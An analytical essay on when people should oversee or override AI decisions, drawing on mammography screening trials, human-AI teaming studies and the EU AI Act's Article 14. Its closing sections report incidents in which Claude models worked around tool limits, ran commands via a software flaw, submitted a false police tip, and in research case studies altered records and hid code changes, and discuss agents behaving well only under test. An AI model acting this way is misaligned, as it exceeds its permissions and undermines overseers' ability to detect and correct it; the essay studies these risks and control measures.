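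In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women, the AI decided how many radiologists would read each examination. Two radiologists read the examinations it gave the top score of 10, and one read the rest. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

In PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged more than half of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert prompted her to reconsider.

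ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, used the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the examination to a panel of radiologists, even if neither of the first two had flagged it.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | AI-supported reading against two radiologists | Two radiologists, at least one with AI, against two without | AI plus one radiologist against two radiologists |
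| Cancers found | 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women | 6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000 | 4% more |
| Women recalled | 2.2% against 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 3.7% against 3.8% | 4% fewer |
| Reading load | 44% lower | 57% lower in a simulation | One radiologist's reading instead of two |

The MASAI figures for cancers and reading load come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and those for recalls come from *Augmentation or erosion?*.

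Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not always a benefit. In PRAIM, much of the increase was in cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. A better test is how many cancers appear between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), which gives MASAI's final results, reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, which meets the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

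This is strong evidence that AI can take over much of the second radiologist's work. No group in MASAI relied on the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist makes the AI more accurate.

### What the radiologists added to a "normal" tag

PRAIM recorded what happened when radiologists overruled the AI's normal tag. Of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, 1,905 led radiologists to recall the woman, and 20 of those women had cancer. Radiologists recalled about 94 women without cancer for each cancer that the AI would have missed. Among all the women recalled in that group, about one in seven had cancer.

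The researchers also simulated what would happen if nobody read the tagged examinations. The AI group would have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, instead of 17.6% more, and would have recalled 15% fewer women, instead of 2.5% fewer. Automating only the low-risk cases would therefore have missed few of the known cancers and avoided many recalls.

The simulation counts only cancers that somebody found, and the tag may have stopped radiologists from finding more. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the control group, where nobody used the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI also classified as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group's tagged examinations instead of 20. Chance could only just explain the gap, and radiologists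 chose which examinations to read with AI, so it's only a hint of over-reliance. If the over-reliance is real, automating these examinations would miss more than the 20 cancers in the simulation.

### Alerts that radiologists dismissed

In PRAIM, radiologists saw safety-net alerts on 2,233 examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious. They rejected 1,156 (52%) of the alerts and accepted the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers in the AI group. Without the alert, the radiologist who saw it would have passed the examination as unsuspicious.

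In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel dismissed more than 95% of the examinations that only the AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rates for each combination of readers. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

| Who flagged the examination | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
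| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and two radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled women more often when two radiologists had flagged them than when the AI and one radiologist had. Yet examinations in the second group led to nearly seven times as many cancer diagnoses. The panel evidently gave a colleague's opinion more weight than the AI's, but the results suggest it should have given the AI's more.

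It is harder to say how many of the dismissed flags were correct, because the women went home without further tests. The panel may have picked out the few convincing cases and rightly dismissed the rest, which could explain the high cancer rate among women recalled after only the AI had flagged them. The researchers note that the AI may also have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Both teams planned to look for later cancers among the women whose flags radiologists had dismissed, which would show how many of the dismissals were mistaken.

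### Confident errors

Under full selective automation, nobody would look at the cases on which the AI is confidently wrong. In a Dutch proposal that illustrates this risk, Sarah Verboom and colleagues had an AI estimate both the chance of cancer and its own uncertainty, and let it read an examination alone only when it was certain. AJMC's *AI assisted mammography practical applications* reports that the AI was more accurate on the examinations it classed as certain. Radiologists would still read 61.9% of examinations, and the recall rate would stay almost the same as with two radiologists.

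AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a woman with an early cancer that radiologists found from small calcium deposits on the image. The AI would have cleared her examination with certainty, so under the proposed division of cases, radiologists would never have seen it.

A hospital could have radiologists recheck a random sample of the automated cases, but serious errors are so rare that this would reveal little. At the rate in PRAIM's AI group, radiologists who rechecked 5% of the examinations tagged as normal would read about 7,700 of them to find one cancer. Monitoring would have to rely mainly on cancers that appear before the next screening round, so a problem can take two years to show up. Vara, which makes the software used in PRAIM, already advertises automated reports for unremarkable examinations on its page *Autonomous AI for European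 Breast Screening*.

### Fewer cases, and harder ones

Selective automation also changes the mix of cases left for people. In PRAIM's AI group, removing the examinations tagged as normal would have raised the prevalence of cancer from about 6 to about 16 per 1,000. This might help radiologists, because people tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are less rare. But radiologists would read only the examinations that the AI had not tagged as normal, and these took longer to read.

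Radiologists might also lose skill. Berger and colleagues raise this worry about the AI-as-advisor arrangement, where people may come to depend on the advice. With selective automation, radiologists would still decide the difficult examinations themselves, which should keep some skills in use. But trainees would see far fewer normal breasts and could find it harder to learn what ordinary variation looks like. If the software later failed, radiologists would have to go back to reading every examination. Their skills would probably decline over years, so counting the cancers found during a trial is a poor way to detect the loss.

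### When the AI's doubts are a poor guide

People can't improve on the AI's answers in the cases it is unsure about if they find those cases even harder. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. More than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions. The researchers calibrated the confidence of both, chose cutoffs using 40% of the questions, and tested those cutoffs on the rest. They left out one source on which the AI was almost always right.

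The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions. Accuracy rose to 69.3% when people answered the questions they seemed more likely to get right, judging by their confidence and the AI's. On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and most people were right, so giving people exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to almost 78%. But the AI's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

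On a set of questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%, so handing all of these questions to people without help would have lowered accuracy. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, they were right 38.3% of the time. Most of that gain came from adopting correct suggestions, and they did not get significantly better at questions where the AI was wrong.

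These participants were not specialists, and a physicist would have done better on the physics questions. The fact-checkers weren't specialists either, but they could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which probably explains why they beat it on the statements where its confidence was low. Before a hospital lets an AI decide the cases where the AI's confidence is high, it should therefore measure how well its own staff do on the remaining cases.

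### Asking a second person when the first disagrees

Another way to choose which cases need more attention is to see where a person and an AI disagree. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues propose that the two answer without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person reviews only the disputed cases.

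The researchers calculated how this would have worked in their ten datasets, using answers that people had given without AI. It would have been more accurate than the AI-as-advisor arrangement in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person would have had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

The improvement comes from correct AI answers that the first person would have rejected. A second person sided with the AI on 71% of these, about twice the rate at which people adopted correct advice they had disagreed with. The second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, well below the rate for people who received advice. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, the gains were larger than the losses.

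This procedure needs no measure of the AI's confidence, but it stops helping once the AI is accurate enough. When two people are each right 75% of the time and all errors are independent, they improve on the AI only if it is right less than 90% of the time. If each person is right 85% of the time, that limit rises to about 97%.

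## Should people lose the power to override?

Selective automation takes some decisions away from people. A bolder proposal would abolish the override wherever the AI is more accurate than its supervisor. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. On the cases it will meet in real use, the AI alone is more accurate than the person.
2. The person can't pick out the AI's errors well enough to break even.
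3. No affordable change in training, information or procedure would enable her to.
4. Accuracy, with each error weighted by the harm it does, is the right standard for choosing who decides.

If all four are true, every supervisor who can overrule individual decisions will do more harm than good on average and should lose that power.

The psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl came close to saying that people should lose the power to override in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They left open whether clinicians who overrode the formula less often might improve on it. Hügli and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they recommend that screeners stop judging which explosives alarms to act on.

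Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, ask whether a more reliable decision-maker should be subordinate to a less reliable one. They describe an experiment in which people had a few seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. People working alone made errors about 15% of the time when they had six or eight seconds and 20% when they had five, and the AI alone did best. Söffker and Shyshova also point out that people choose an AI's design, training data and rules, so they still have a good deal of influence over decisions the AI makes alone.

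In-Mind makes the "badbetter" case against human overrides but rejects removing people. It calls the idea impractical, undesirable and often ethically unacceptable, and adds that it would limit performance to the AI's level when a good team might do better. This last reason matters only if such a team is achievable, which would contradict the third premise.

### Better on which cases?

Results from Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO seem to strongly support the first premise. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the system and individual doctors diagnosed simulated patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical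 emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised an earlier version of this research for testing only 21 doctors and denying them textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues. The newer figures address part of this criticism. References closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, leaving the system well ahead. But the doctors still worked without specialist colleagues, and simulated cases can't show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments of real patients with doctors' assessments.

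Another 2026 study in *Science* tested a model in conditions closer to real use. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included actual emergency cases. In one, the model correctly suggested from a patient's medical records that lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. But someone had to examine the patient and write those records first, so the result doesn't show how the model would do without a doctor to gather the evidence.

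Even a fair test on real patients can go out of date. Suppose software reads 93% of scans correctly from the scanners its developers tested it on, but only 70% from a new scanner model, while a radiologist reads 85% correctly from both. The software will be more accurate on average until more than a third of the scans come from the new model, but on those scans it will be 15 points worse than the radiologist from the start. A hospital that checked only the average would remove the radiologist's power to override the software on the scans where patients most needed it.

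The reference answers used to judge accuracy can also be wrong. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI matches the reference answer 93 times and a doctor matches it 90 times, but five of the reference answers are mistaken. If the AI learned from similar records, it might repeat four of those mistakes while the doctor repeats only one. The AI is then actually right in 90 cases and the doctor in 93. Reference errors matter most where the reference is a panel's opinion, as in the chest X-ray experiment, and least where a biopsy or a later event establishes the correct answer.

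The first premise could still be true, and a hospital could establish it for some narrow tasks with stable equipment and reliable outcomes. But a benchmark result isn't enough to do so. ESR Essentials noted that in mammography, AI's lead on test sets largely disappears in comparisons with routine screening.

### What would show that supervisors can do better

A large lead for the AI doesn't prove that a supervisor would do harm. Microsoft's study did not have doctors supervise MAI-DxO, but the break-even formula for questions with several answers gives some idea of how well they would need to do. On the complex cases, doctors working alone found the right diagnosis 36% of the time. If a doctor did equally well after overriding a wrong diagnosis, she would have to be about 14 times as likely to override a wrong diagnosis as a right one to break even. On the emergency cases, where doctors alone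 were right 47% of the time, the ratio falls to about 8.5. In practice, she would probably need a higher ratio, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be difficult for her too.

A hospital can test the second premise on its own staff. On yes-or-no questions where all errors do equal harm, the premise is false if more than half of the staff's overrides are right. The supervisor in the running example is right in 38% of her overrides. The hospital would need to know the outcomes of about 130 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that her rate is below half. She would make that many overrides in about 1,800 cases, but learning their outcomes is difficult.

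Meyer (2024) reports in *Doing AI* that less knowledgeable users can do worse with an aid than the aid would alone, while experts gain little from it. A hospital should therefore test trainees and specialists separately. It should also separately test cases where people have something to check the aid's answer against, because people who do have the best record of useful overrides.

The third premise is false only if an affordable change can get people past the break-even ratio. The most promising change so far is the feedback that Tel Aviv students received, which removed most of the loss but didn't produce a gain. Giving supervisors information that the AI lacks, or quotations that they can check, might do more. An employer that has tried none of these can't reasonably assume that they would fail. One that has tried them should test them again when the AI improves, because the break-even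 ratio will have risen.

### What accuracy leaves out

Meyer draws on older research that proposed four rules for dividing work between people and machines. One gives each task to whoever does it best, and another weighs costs against benefits. The argument for abolishing overrides uses only these two. A third rule allows the law to reserve a task for people, and the fourth considers the emotional needs of the people involved and their need to understand the process. Meyer notes, for example, that the public tolerates fewer accidents from driverless cars than from human drivers. A regulator who respects that preference may keep human drivers on the road even when driverless cars would be safer.

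Defenders of the override usually begin with accountability. Söffker and Shyshova report the common view that only people can bear moral responsibility, so a person must be answerable for decisions about life and death. But making a person answerable for a decision doesn't give her control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure and protect the company that built it, even if she had little chance of preventing the failure.

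Removing the override would end this unfairness to the operator, but it would leave victims with nobody to hold to account unless the law made someone else liable. The hospital that chose the software and set its threshold is a natural candidate. It has more influence over the number of errors than a radiologist with 16 seconds for each image, and it can afford insurance. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason for settling liability before automating a decision than for having a person approve each one.

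People should also be able to contest a decision that affects them. That requires reasons they can understand and a reviewer with the authority to reconsider, but the reviewer can step in after the AI has decided. Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects 40 applicants. Some will appeal, and they may bring documents the software never had, which give the reviewer a much better basis for an override than a general feeling of doubt. The reviewer also leaves alone the thousands of decisions that nobody disputes.

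Appeals work badly when the people harmed by a mistake don't know about it. A woman whose mammogram the software wrongly clears doesn't know she has a reason to appeal, and neither do the passengers on a plane when security misses a dangerous bag. In these cases, someone else has to look for the errors.

Legitimacy is the hardest of these objections to answer with better statistics. A defendant may feel entitled to be heard by a judge before going to jail, even if an algorithm would predict his behaviour more accurately. On this view, jail is justified partly by the procedure that leads to it, and a judge who can't change the outcome can't give a real hearing. This is a stronger argument for giving override power to judges who listen to defendants than to the bail judges described earlier, who typically decided from a written report and asked the defendant nothing.

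Acting on this concern also means accepting more errors. In the running example, the supervisor adds 18.5 errors to every 1,000 cases. A society might accept that many in bail decisions to preserve a human hearing. They would be harder to justify in mammography, where most patients presumably care more about whether the answer is right. Human review is also slower. Meyer contrasts an algorithm that can process thousands of credit applications an hour with a person who needs several minutes for one.

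Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The promise of oversight also gives false assurance, because agencies can use it to justify algorithms they should not have adopted. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

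Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that any proposed oversight works. The plan would then go to public review. He does not conclude that the algorithm should decide alone. The argument for abolishing overrides is therefore incomplete, because when a supervisor can't catch an AI's errors, an agency could remove the AI instead of the supervisor. If the first premise is true, removing the AI makes decisions less accurate, but that may be acceptable where the decision needs a legitimacy that the AI can't provide.

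### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law in Article 14 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

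- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires a warning about over-reliance but doesn't mention unnecessary overrides. A provider could perhaps address these under the first item, since an overseer who understands what a system can do should know whether it is more accurate than she is. But a warning about over-reliance can make a team less accurate, as the earlier example of the supervisor showed.

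The article also requires human confirmation of outputs only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This suggests that organisations using other systems might comply by giving staff the power to intervene, without making them approve each decision. Courts have yet to rule on this.

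The EU's data protection law may be a bigger obstacle to full automation. Meyer notes that its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to algorithmic decisions on important aspects of their lives. That right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by its Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The first group includes AI for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the second includes AI in medical devices, according to the National Law Review. A hospital's mammography software would normally belong to the second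 group.

Regulators will also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily answer this. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists and that staff have had a lecture on automation bias, but not to find out whether staff can recognise an error. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting in which people use it. Even if a provider writes a good manual, the employer decides how much time a screener has for each decision.

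Regulators could test part of this by requiring organisations to report the accuracy of the AI alone, of the staff alone and of the two together, with misses and false alarms counted separately. Article 14 doesn't require these figures. Without them, an organisation could comply with the article's wording while increasing the risks it is meant to reduce.

### When errors may not be accidents

Every calculation so far uses an AI's past errors to predict its future ones. That is reasonable for software that rates how suspicious an X-ray looks, as long as the patients and equipment stay much the same. It is less safe for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and can act on the world. Training might give an agent aims that its developers did not intend. The agent would then act harmfully when doing so served those aims, perhaps only when it was not being tested.

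Accuracy figures offer little protection against this. Suppose a system does something harmful in one case out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no example. A perfect score would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in 10,000. No number of test cases would be enough if the system behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

The AI company Anthropic makes a related argument in the constitution it published in January 2026, which explains how its Claude models should act and why. Anthropic wants Claude to generally prioritize safety when aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. People can't yet verify whether a model has these flaws, so the argument still applies when the model outscores them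 on every benchmark.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of its web-fetching tool. In most cases, the model could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

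*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a form on a police site indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

These cases are weak evidence of bad aims. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact and that clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of them. In an earlier assessment of more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and did not try to hide what they had done. But a model without a secret aim can still be dangerous if it pursues its assigned one too persistently. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the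 situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

Anthropic has also looked directly for unwanted aims, and describes case studies in which models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model or shaping an evaluation. Their actions included altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human acting on the model's behalf. Researchers designed these studies to find failures, so they show that such behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

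The safety concern is about systems that can plan and act, so it isn't a reason to let a radiologist overrule her mammography software, which only produces a score and some marks. Letting people override single decisions is also a poor defence against a system that deliberately misleads them, because such a system would favour errors they can't recognise. Requiring approval for individual actions makes more sense when an action is irreversible and easy to check. For example, anyone asked to approve the false tip would only have needed to ask whether the model had any information about the murder.

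### Checking the system instead of each case

People can keep control of an AI without deciding every case. They can audit a sample of its decisions, investigate complaints, change its threshold, or stop using it. An auditor who disagrees with an output can record the disagreement and have someone establish the right answer, instead of replacing the output on the spot. If she is wrong, this wastes time but doesn't harm a patient.

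However, audits are bad at finding rare failures. The table below gives the probability that nobody notices any of a system's harmful outputs. It compares a supervisor who reviews every case and recognises 40% of the harmful outputs with an auditor who reviews a random 5% of cases but, with more time and evidence, recognises 90% of the harmful outputs among them. The figures are invented and assume that each output has an independent chance of being noticed.

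| Harmful outputs | Supervisor reviews every case | Auditor reviews 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 96% |
| 5 | 8% | 79% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 10% |
| 200 | Almost 0% | 0.01% |

The supervisor is far better at catching the first few failures, which is a serious argument for keeping her where one failure could be catastrophic. Her advantage shrinks if the harmful outputs resemble one another, because someone who doesn't recognise the first may not recognise the fiftieth either. Her overrides help protect later cases only if her employer collects them and looks for a pattern. The employer could collect the same information from supervisors who can flag a decision but not reverse it alone.

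The power to stop a whole system involves different tradeoffs from the power to override single decisions. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a week and uses software that is right on 93% of them. Experts recheck 200 random cases each week, and the hospital switches the software off if they find 25 or more errors. When the software is working normally, they expect to find 14, and chance alone would trigger a stop about once in five years. If accuracy fell to 80%, the first weekly check would almost certainly trigger a stop, while a fall to 90% would take about seven weeks on average to trigger one.

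Suppose each false stop lasts a week and the radiologists, working alone, are right on 85% of cases. They will make about 80 more errors that week than the software would have. Over the same five years, the supervisor from the running example would add about 4,800 errors by overriding individual decisions. False stops add far fewer errors in this example because they are so rare.

The comparison favors audits by assuming that experts can quickly establish the right answer in a fifth of all cases. That would be expensive in most hospitals and impossible in mammography, where some cancers take years to appear. When the right answer isn't known until much later, a hospital has to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the share of patients the software flags. These signs can reveal a broken scanner but may miss a slow decline in the software's accuracy.

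When Anthropic discovered the unintended actions, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. This system-level response protected outside websites without requiring anyone to judge each click. The safety argument supports this kind of control better than it supports routine overrides, because a shutdown still works when people can't tell which output is harmful. But someone has to be willing to shut the system off, and a company loses money while it is off. A hospital that depends on its software may no longer employ enough radiologists to read the images without it, so it needs a tested plan for working without the AI before it gives up case-by-case review.
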